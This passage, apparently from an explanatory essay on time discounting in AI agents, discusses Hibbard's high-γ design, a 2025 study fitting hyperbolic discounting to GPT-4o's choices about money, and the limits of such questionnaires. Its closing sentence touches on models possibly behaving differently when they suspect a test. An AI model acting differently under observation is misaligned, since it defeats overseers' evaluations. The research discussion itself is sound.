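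The same gap affects Hibbard's design in the opposite direction. A machine trained with γ = 0.9999 has an incentive to care about people's distant happiness, but it might learn only habits that earned reward in training and apply them badly in decades the training never covered.

### Asking models about money now and money later

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between a sum of money now and different sums after various delays. A hyperbolic discount curve fit GPT-4o's choices better than a geometric one.

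If a model treats $1,000 now as equal to $1,500 in a year, the equivalent amount in two years is $2,250 under geometric discounting and $2,000 under hyperbolic discounting. An agent that acted on hyperbolic weights would have the time inconsistency described earlier.

Such questionnaires can show whether a model's answers form a regular pattern, whether that pattern holds when the wording changes, and whether it differs between models. This matters when people ask chatbots for financial advice, because a model that discounts steeply in its answers may recommend spending too soon.

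A language model's answers to questions about sooner and later payments are weak evidence about its own aims. The model has no use for $1,000 and does not live through a year's delay. Its training data also includes a great deal about how people make these choices, including the experiments that established hyperbolic discounting, so it could reproduce the human pattern without having any time preference. Its answers may also depend on whether it interprets the question as being about itself, a typical person or the user.

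Researchers also can't infer the discount factor used in training from a model's answers to questions about money. A model trained with γ = 1 within each reply can still answer as an impatient person would. To learn how far ahead a model's aims extend, researchers would have to observe what it gives up now for an effect that comes after its last reward, in a setting where it has no reason to suspect a test.
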